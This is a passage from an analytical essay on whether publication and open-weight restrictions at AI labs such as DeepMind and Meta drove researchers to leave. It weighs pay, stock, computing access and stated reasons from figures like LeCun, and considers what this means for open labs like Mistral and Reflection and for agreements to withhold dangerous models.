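Zeki called the difference a net loss of language-model specialists, but DeepMind probably gained them in absolute terms. With two arrivals for each departure, 200 people join for every 100 who leave, and about 31 of the newcomers and 19 of the leavers are language-model specialists. Their share of the staff may still be falling. Comparing leavers with newcomers also doesn't show who was most likely to leave, which would require comparing leavers with the people who stayed. Language-model specialists might have left at a higher rate under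 any publication policy, because they are the people competitors most want to hire.

### The authors of AlphaFold and Llama

Departures are easier to track among a paper's named authors than across a whole department. DeepMind's 2021 paper on AlphaFold2 had 29 authors, 13 of whom had left the lab by August 2026. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) put turnover among engineers at large technology companies at about 9% a year. At that rate, about 11 of the 29 would be expected to leave in five years.

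Meta lost researchers from its first Llama paper much faster. The paper came out in February 2023 with 14 authors, and by May 2025 only Hugo Touvron, Xavier Martinet and Faisal Azhar were still at the company. At 9% a year, about three would have left in that time. Instead, 11 did, after more than five years at Meta on average. Business Insider's *Meta's Llama AI team has been bleeding talent* traced them through their LinkedIn profiles.

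| Employer in May 2025 | Authors | When they left Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Guillaume Lample, Timothée Lacroix, Marie-Anne Lachaux, Thibaut Lavril, Baptiste Rozière | First half of 2023, except Rozière in August 2024 |
| Kyutai | Edouard Grave | February 2023 |
| Microsoft | Gautier Izacard | March 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Armand Joulin | May 2023 |
| Anthropic | Eric Hambro | November 2023 |
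| Cohere | Aurélien Rodriguez | July 2024 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Naman Goyal | February 2025 |

All 11 authors had left before Meta's turn away from openness became public in the second half of 2025, so these departures can't have been a response to it. Seven left in the first half of 2023, when Meta was becoming more open and was about to release the weights of Llama 2 for commercial use.

Their destinations don't clearly show a preference for openness. Five were at Mistral, which built its reputation on open-weight models, and Grave was at Kyutai, a nonprofit lab in Paris that publishes its research. Meta was releasing weights too, so these six didn't need to leave to work on open models. Lample and Lacroix co-founded Mistral, and the others there may have wanted to work with them, own part of a young company or stay in Paris. The remaining five were mostly at companies less open than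 Meta.

Fourteen people are too few to support a general rule, especially when several left to build the same company. But openness was not enough to keep them. Meta may even have helped them find investors and other employers by publicly crediting them for Llama.

### Other reasons people moved

In 2025 Meta was offering some researchers enormous pay packages while becoming less open, so money is a much better explanation than publication for the 21% of DeepMind's leavers who went there. But according to OODA Loop, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that employees were staying even though he refused to match such offers. He thought matching them would be unfair to equally talented colleagues.

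Those employees also owned shares that might soon be worth a great deal. By August 2026 Anthropic was aiming for a stock-market value of $2 trillion and had more than 2,500 employees, according to Fore (2026). If employees held 5% of the company, the average employee's stake would be worth about $40 million. That is far more than the wage discounts economists measured among biologists. Stock in a company that hasn't yet listed can attract people from a rival and stop them from leaving, so it could explain much of Anthropic's high ratio. Amodei has reportedly worried that AI workers are putting money ahead of mission.

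Computing power may matter as much to researchers as money. The Star's *Google’s own AI researchers jockey for access to its computing* (May 2026) described researchers who sometimes felt they were losing out on Google's own AI chips to paying customers. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* summarised CNBC reporting that this frustrated many researchers and that Google was selling the same chips to rivals such as Anthropic. A DeepMind researcher could therefore get more use of Google's chips by leaving Google. The Decoder's article also blamed bureaucracy but did not mention publication rules.

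A shortage of chips also reduces what researchers can publish, so it is hard to separate from a restriction on papers as a reason for leaving. A researcher may say she left because she couldn't publish or because she couldn't get chips, and be right either way.

The same is true of pressure to work on products. Google wanted Gemini to catch up with its competitors, which gave it a reason both to move researchers onto Gemini and to hold back papers that might help others. Even if departures rose in the same month as the new rules, the change in people's daily work could have been the cause. Frustration with the product itself may also have led some people to leave. By August 2026, Google had missed three release dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro (Nolan, 2026).

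Layoffs particularly affect Meta's figures. Career profiles rarely distinguish people who resigned from people who were laid off, and Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division in October 2025. For example, if Meta had hired 3,000 researchers and engineers that year and lost 1,000, including 400 to layoffs, its ratio of hires to departures would be 3 to 1. Counting only resignations would raise it to 5 to 1, close to OpenAI's 5.7. The departure of a researcher laid off from FAIR also isn't evidence that she cared about openness, even if she did.

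Military work can explain some of the latest departures from DeepMind but not the earlier ones, because Google's agreement with the Pentagon came in April 2026, about a year after the publication rules became public. *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026) summarises New York magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic or DeepMind. Some objected to military work, some feared that companies would lose control of the technology, and some thought they could study its effects on jobs better from outside, but a count of departures doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

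Some labs also lose people for reasons that have little to do with their policies. Thinking Machines, a well-funded start-up, lost four of its co-founders within a year, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026). When every lab wants to hire the same few people, turnover will probably be high even at labs that treat them well.

Pay and stock seem to matter most in where people chose to go, while chips and product pressure are more likely to explain why they wanted to leave DeepMind. The publication rules could have added to their dissatisfaction without being its main cause.

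### A study that could separate the causes

A better study would follow individual researchers from before the restriction until after it. Much of the data exists. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a review of research on scientific progress, describes how Jurowetzki and colleagues followed 143,000 AI researchers through 1.7 million papers from 2000 to 2021. But a researcher disappears from the publication record when her employer stops her from publishing, so the study would also need career profiles like Zeki's.

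The researchers running the study would first divide generative AI staff at DeepMind into those who published often before 2025 and those who seldom did. They would then do the same at a lab whose rules did not change that year. OpenAI might be suitable, since it had been withholding details of its best models since 2023. Let F be the change in the yearly departure rate among frequent publishers and S the change among people who seldom published. The estimated effect of the rules is

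(F − S at DeepMind) − (F − S at the other lab).

Suppose departures at DeepMind rose from 10% to 20% a year among frequent publishers and from 10% to 14% among the rest. The difference between the two increases is six percentage points. Taking this difference removes the effect of anything that affected both groups equally, such as the Pentagon contract or a missed release date. But frequent publishers may also be better known and receive more outside offers. The same comparison at the other lab helps account for this. If departures there rose from 10% to 13% among frequent publishers and from 10% to 12% among the rest, the difference is one point, which leaves five points as the estimated effect of the rules.

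Detecting an effect of that size would take a large sample. With 500 researchers in each group, before and after the change, the standard error would be about four points, so a five-point difference could easily be due to chance. The study would need nearly 1,400 in each group to make the effect twice its standard error. That may be more generative AI researchers than one lab has, so the study would probably have to combine several labs that changed their rules at different times.

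This method also fails if frequent publishers lost more computing time than their colleagues. Comparing them with DeepMind's biologists and roboticists would help, because the biologists and roboticists compete for the same chips but were hardly affected by the embargo. The study should also include where people went and whether they resigned or lost their jobs. Interviewers could ask leavers which offers they had turned down, much as Stern did with biologists. Someone who rejected a larger offer from a closed lab to join an open one would be far better evidence than someone who simply left.

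A researcher's publication count is an imperfect measure of how much she cares about publishing, since some people write papers only because their managers expect it. A lab could get a better measure by asking recruits, before it restricts publication, how large a raise they would want in exchange for giving up publishing. Roach and Sauermann's surveys of young scientists show that this is practical. The answers might also help distinguish people who wanted the career benefits of publishing from those who objected to restrictions on principle.

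DeepMind could run the most convincing test of whether blocking papers makes researchers leave, because it knows which papers its reviewers blocked, which they narrowly approved, and who later resigned. If researchers whose papers were blocked left much more often than those whose similar papers barely passed, pay, stock and military contracts would be unlikely to explain the difference, since both groups worked at the same company at the same time.

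## Why researchers say they left, and what they did next

Most of the evidence about why researchers left comes from their own accounts. Yann LeCun has explained his departure from Meta more often than any other researcher has explained theirs, and the reasons he gives have varied.

### LeCun's reasons

The earliest evidence of why Yann LeCun left Meta is from September 2025, when he reportedly talked to colleagues about quitting over the company's extra review of papers from FAIR, its AI research lab. On a podcast in December, a month after he announced his departure, he said that industrial labs, possibly including Meta, were becoming secretive.

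LeCun emphasised other reasons for leaving in a Financial Times interview published in January 2026. He said that staying had become politically difficult, and that the people Meta had hired to build superintelligence were "completely LLM-pilled", meaning convinced that large language models would lead to it. LeCun was working on world models, which learn from video how the physical world behaves. Meta was not interested in their possible uses in jet engines and heavy industry.

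In March, LeCun told WIRED that Meta had needed to catch up with other companies on language models, "which is not my interest", according to eWeek's *Yann LeCun, Meta’s Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* (2026). French Tech Journal reported that at VivaTech in June he complained about short-term goals at FAIR and talk of restricting publications. A month later, he returned to language models and industrial uses in a talk covered in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* (2026).

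| Date | Setting | Complaint or reason |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Talks with colleagues | Extra review of FAIR's papers |
| December 2025 | Podcast | Labs becoming secretive |
| January 2026 | Financial Times | Politics, language models, industrial uses |
| March 2026 | WIRED | Meta's focus on language models |
| June 2026 | VivaTech | Short-term goals, talk of restricting publications |
| July 2026 | RAISE Summit, Paris | Meta's focus on language models, industrial uses |

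Meta's research direction comes up in four of these six accounts and secrecy in three. This rough count suggests that openness mattered to LeCun but wasn't his main reason for leaving. If Meta had dropped the review in October 2025, he would still have reported to Alexandr Wang at a company committed to a technology he thought was a dead end. If Meta had kept the review but prioritized world models, he might have stayed to argue, since he says that Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, both backed his research. That is less certain, because the review apparently upset him enough in September that he considered quitting.

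The two complaints probably made each other worse. A scientist whose employer ignores his ideas can still publish them and persuade the rest of his field, but if the employer can also hold back his papers, he may never get the chance to show that he was right. The review also affected LeCun's own work more directly than Meta's plans for its language models did. He had barely been involved in building those models since the first Llama, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

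LeCun also told Heikkilä that many people at Meta, perhaps including Wang, would like him to stop telling the world that language models could not lead to superintelligence, but that he could not do so and keep his integrity as a scientist. He did not describe any order to keep quiet. If openness includes speech as well as papers, it was a larger part of his quarrel with Meta than the review alone would suggest.

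LeCun meets all three tests for a departure over openness. He left after the restriction, went to a lab that promised to publish, and plainly cared about publishing. Yet he describes openness as a secondary reason for leaving. Less famous researchers with fewer complaints would be better evidence, but they rarely give interviews.

### Pineau, Brundage and the founders of Mistral

Joelle Pineau had been the public face of Meta's open approach to AI, according to Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025). She announced her departure in April 2025, months before anyone reported the extra review of FAIR's papers. In her statement, she did not complain about openness, but mentioned the accelerating AI race and wrote that it was "time to create space for others to pursue the work".

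Pineau may have had complaints she kept to herself. She had led the world-model project inside FAIR, so she too had reason to worry about Meta's growing focus on language models. But she went to Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to businesses and had released the weights of several models for non-commercial use only. Most companies could use Llama commercially, so Cohere was, if anything, less open than Meta was when she left. She lived in Montreal and taught at McGill University, which may have made a Canadian company more attractive.

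Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who co-wrote the Llama paper and then co-founded Mistral, can't have left Meta in protest at secrecy, because Meta was becoming more open at the time. But starting a company let them decide whether to release its models, at least while they controlled it. They could not have made that decision at Meta.

Of the researchers who left, Miles Brundage most clearly cited publishing as a reason when he left OpenAI in October 2024. He also wanted to be less biased and felt he had done much of what he set out to do at the company. He then founded a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies, and OpenAI's reviewers have no say over what he writes there.

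Brundage needed little money to regain his freedom to publish, because research on AI policy takes little more than time and access to information. LeCun raised about $1 billion to continue his work outside Meta. A researcher who trains the largest language models would need even more, so she may accept restrictions that a policy researcher would not. Policy and theory staff will therefore probably leave a lab over publication restrictions more readily than its model builders, even if they all care equally about publishing.

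Some people who argued for openness stayed at their labs. Bosworth, LeCun's ally in the Llama 2 debates, was still at Meta when it withheld the weights of Muse Spark. He may have agreed with the decision, disagreed and kept arguing, or stayed because he liked the job. Meta returned to open weights while he was there, but nobody has reported what part he played.

Others took jobs at labs that keep their best models closed. Armand Joulin, another Llama author, went to Google DeepMind in 2023 and helped lead the work on Gemma, a family of small open-weight models, while Google kept Gemini closed. His colleague Eric Hambro went to Anthropic, which has no comparable open models. Researchers may build an open model at Meta without believing in openness as a principle, and those who do believe in it may care more about something else.

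### Why people don't always give their real reasons

Departing employees may have agreed not to criticise their employer. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking people who left to promise never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. Brundage left five months later, so he had less reason to hold back than someone who had left a year earlier. Most of DeepMind's London staff are under a similar promise, so a polite farewell from one of them is very weak evidence of why they left.

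Founders also have to please investors, and LeCun was raising money when he spoke to the Financial Times. Investors want to hear that his idea is right and that his former employer had no use for it, which is roughly what he said. They care less about a dispute over the review of papers. When he recruits scientists, he has more reason to emphasize publishing, because a promise to publish may attract them. He also had a reason to be polite about Meta, since his company and Meta were discussing a partnership by March.

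Later events can also distort how researchers remember their reasons for leaving. Meta withheld Muse Spark's weights in April, and by the time LeCun spoke at VivaTech in June, former Meta employees were routinely asked about openness. He may have given the publication limits more weight because of Meta's decision. The complaints from September 2025 don't have this problem, but they reached the public through anonymous sources.

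Researchers' actions after leaving are harder to fake than their stated reasons for leaving. Someone who says he left over openness and then runs a secretive company probably cared about openness less than he claimed, or found it harder to maintain than he expected.

### What the new labs promised and released

LeCun's company, AMI Labs, comes closest to promising researchers open publication. On its website, it proposes to work with academic researchers "via open publications and open source", just above an invitation to join. Like Facebook's promise to LeCun in 2013, the statement includes no rule for exceptions.

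So far AMI's openness seems to consist mostly of papers. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that on October 29, 2026, LeCun and Randall Balestriero posted a study arguing that a small, well-trained model can form a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times its size. That study supports AMI's main bet, so a better test of the company's openness would be whether it also publishes results that embarrass it. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) described preprints from LeCun's circle in May as supporting his theory while showing that current models were still brittle. That is encouraging, though it is unclear how many of the researchers worked for AMI.

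AMI has not yet had to decide whether to publish the work behind a valuable product. LeCun expected only "baby" versions of his systems by the end of 2026. He also accepts that companies will stop publishing work close to their products, so AMI could keep its commercial models secret without contradicting his position.

Mistral and Reflection AI have made their promises mainly to customers, and the promises are about releasing model weights. Mistral says it is committed to building the world's most capable models and "releasing them openly", so that companies and institutions can control their own AI. Reflection, founded by two former DeepMind researchers, makes a similar pitch. Its chief executive, Misha Laskin, argued that people can own intelligence only if it is open (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*). A researcher who joins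 either company can expect it to release models, but neither statement gives her a right to publish papers.

Both companies announced models in October 2026 before anyone could download them.

| Company | Model | Announced | Weights released | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Beam | October 5 | October 16 | 11 days |
| Mistral | Large 4 | October 6 | October 29 | 23 days |
| Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | By August 10 | October 15 | At least 66 days |

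Mistral released the weights for Large 4 two days after the promised date of October 27 (Stanciuc 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). It kept training the model during the delay, and the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, rose from 28% to 41% (Stanciuc 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). People who downloaded Large 4 therefore got a better model than the one Mistral had previewed. Meta, by contrast, had waited until newer models overtook Muse Spark 1.2.

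A wait of a few weeks does outsiders little harm. If a model stays competitive for six months, Mistral's 23-day wait took up about an eighth of that time. An announcement without a firm date is riskier for anyone who relies on it. Reflection missed its original target of early 2026, and in August it still had no public foundation model, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch. Someone who joined in late 2025 to work on open models waited about a year for one to be released.

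Reflection released Beam somewhat more openly than it had planned. In 2025 it intended to publish weights but keep its datasets and full training pipelines private so that it could sell products to companies and governments (Particle.news, *Nvidia Leads $2 Billion Round for Reflection AI*). It has now also released its recipes for post-training, the later stage in which a model learns to carry out tasks (Deutscher, 2026, *Reflection AI open-sources Beam’s weights, post-training recipes*). Beam's Apache 2.0 licence has no revenue limit, unlike Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open.

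### Whether founders stay open once they have investors

Mistral has the longest record, and it has become both more and less open over time. It released its first model in September 2023 under Apache 2.0. In February 2024 it kept the weights of its first Large model private. Willison's *Mistral Large 2* reports that in July 2024 the company released the weights of Large 2 for research and non-commercial use only, and businesses had to pay to use the model. The European Open Source AI Index's *Mistral Large 3* records that Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025 but gave no information about the training data.

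Mistral had outside investors throughout, so their presence alone can't explain both the restriction and its reversal. A change in what it sells is a more likely explanation. Mistral now promotes "sovereign AI", which means helping governments and companies adapt models and run them on their own computers. Those customers want the weights, so releasing them helps sell Mistral's services.

Investors also differ in what they want. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, put about $800 million into the round that valued Reflection at $8 billion, or roughly a tenth of the company. Suppose releasing a model lowers Reflection's value by $1 billion but leads other companies to buy chips that earn Nvidia an extra $300 million. Nvidia would lose about $100 million on its shares but gain about $200 million overall, while an ordinary venture capital fund with the same stake would lose about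 $100 million.

Nvidia has also made a public case for openness. Its *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* argues that start-ups, universities and other organisations can build on open models without training their own or paying the leading labs' prices for every task. This may be true, and it would also mean that more organisations need chips. Nvidia has also invested in AMI. The new labs may therefore have found a sponsor whose interests favour openness, much as advertising once allowed Facebook to be open at little cost.

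Investors put $1.03 billion into AMI at a valuation of $3.5 billion. They own about 29% of the company if that valuation includes the new money, and about 23% if it does not. The founders and staff probably still own most of the shares, but one or two more funding rounds could change that. LeCun is the executive chairman, and Alexandre LeBrun is the chief executive. If a factory owner offers AMI a large sum for exclusive use of a model, LeCun may have to persuade LeBrun and the board to favor openness, as he once had to persuade Zuckerberg.

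The founders have kept to openness reasonably well so far, but mostly while it suited their business. Reflection's next release should be better evidence of their commitment. FutureSearch cites a report that the company plans a larger model for early 2027. By then Reflection will have spent far more on computing and will know how many of Beam's users became paying customers.

### Whether openness moves when a lab closes

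LeCun and AMI best fit the hopeful view that secrecy at one lab doesn't reduce openness overall, because frustrated researchers leave and start open labs. Mistral and Reflection fit it less well. Mistral's founders left Meta while it was becoming more open. Reflection's founders left DeepMind before its stricter publication rules became public, and their company first worked on a programming assistant that relied on other companies' models.

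Openness can also spread to other labs without researchers moving there, because a lab that stops releasing open models leaves its users looking for another one. When Meta stepped back from Llama, companies that wanted a capable Western model to run on their own computers had few good choices, which gave others more reason to release one. Chinese labs benefited first. By Lambert's count, without Muse Spark Open and Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would still have been ahead of the best Western ones in October 2026.

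Open labs can also help each other by making later releases cheaper. OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati started Thinking Machines, which released the weights of its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 after training it partly on data from existing open models, including one from the Chinese lab Moonshot (Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026)). Murati came from a company that keeps its best models closed, but Thinking Machines sells a service for customising models, so its openness may have more to do with its business than with any dispute at OpenAI.

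The main limit is computing power. Marshall (2026) reports in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* that Reflection used 10,500 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for four weeks in one stage of Beam's training. That is about 7 million chip-hours, or $28 million at an assumed $4 an hour. By Turing Post's figures, the company has also signed computing deals with SpaceX and Nebius that could be worth $7.3 billion or more in total. Few groups of departing researchers could raise that much, and those that can may wait months for the hardware.

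Even then, Beam did not match the leading Chinese open models on a widely used test of computer tasks. Muse Spark Open didn't either, but Lambert thought it was clearly the strongest American open model. So Meta released a stronger open model than a company founded by people who had made openness their selling point, even though Meta was still withholding its newest models. Outsiders may therefore get more from a large company that releases some of its work than from a small one that releases everything.

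Money and chips don't fully determine how good a lab's models are. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, Mistral's Large 4 scored 41%, against 6% for Meta's Muse Spark Open and 3% for Beam. Mistral chose which results to publish, but the gap is large, and Meta has far more money. The leading closed models were still better. Mistral reports that in blind comparisons of programming answers, people preferred Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to Large 4 in 78% of cases.

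LeCun has proposed Project Tapestry as a way for smaller organisations to pool their computing power. Countries, universities and companies would each train a copy of a model on their own data and hardware, then send only the resulting parameters to a central server, which would average them into a shared open model. Nobody would have to hand over private data or own a huge data centre. When Steven Levy asked when this would happen, LeCun said it was happening now and pointed to national models in Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India. But those are separate models, and they don't show that dozens of partners can jointly train one good enough to compete with the leading labs.

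### What this means for an agreement to withhold models

AI developers might agree to withhold the weights of models above some level of danger, such as those that could help someone build a biological weapon. A few departures could undermine such an agreement more than they would harm a single secretive lab. If five of a lab's 100 researchers leave over openness, the lab may hardly notice. But if those five build a similar model elsewhere and release its weights, anyone can download it, and the other 95 achieve very little by withholding theirs.

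Some researchers would object on principle. LeCun accused companies like Anthropic of "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal" and compared those who would block the technology to opponents of the printing press. Labs would probably lose fewer people if an agreement covered only the weights of dangerous models and left staff free to publish most of their papers. The agreement would also need a convincing account of the danger, or researchers would suspect established companies of protecting their sales.

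High computing costs would give the agreement some time to work. Reflection needed a year after its $2 billion investment to produce a model, which was still behind the leaders. But that protection weakens as methods improve. If training costs fell as quickly as Meta's did between Llama 4 Maverick and Muse Spark, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost a newcomer less than $100 million a year later. An agreement among today's largest developers might delay an open release by a year or two, which would help if governments and companies used the time to prepare.

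To last longer, the agreement would have to include new labs and Chinese developers, or the companies that rent out large numbers of chips. Reflection, for instance, depended on SpaceX, Nebius, Google and Amazon for computing power. These suppliers are fewer and easier to find than researchers who might start a lab, but they earn money from every customer they accept, and Nvidia has invested in the labs that want to release their models. The American government has also been encouraging open releases. According to FutureSearch, the White House exempted American open-weight models from pre-release security reviews, so a developer that refused to join the agreement could currently publish a model's weights with less official scrutiny than a closed competitor.
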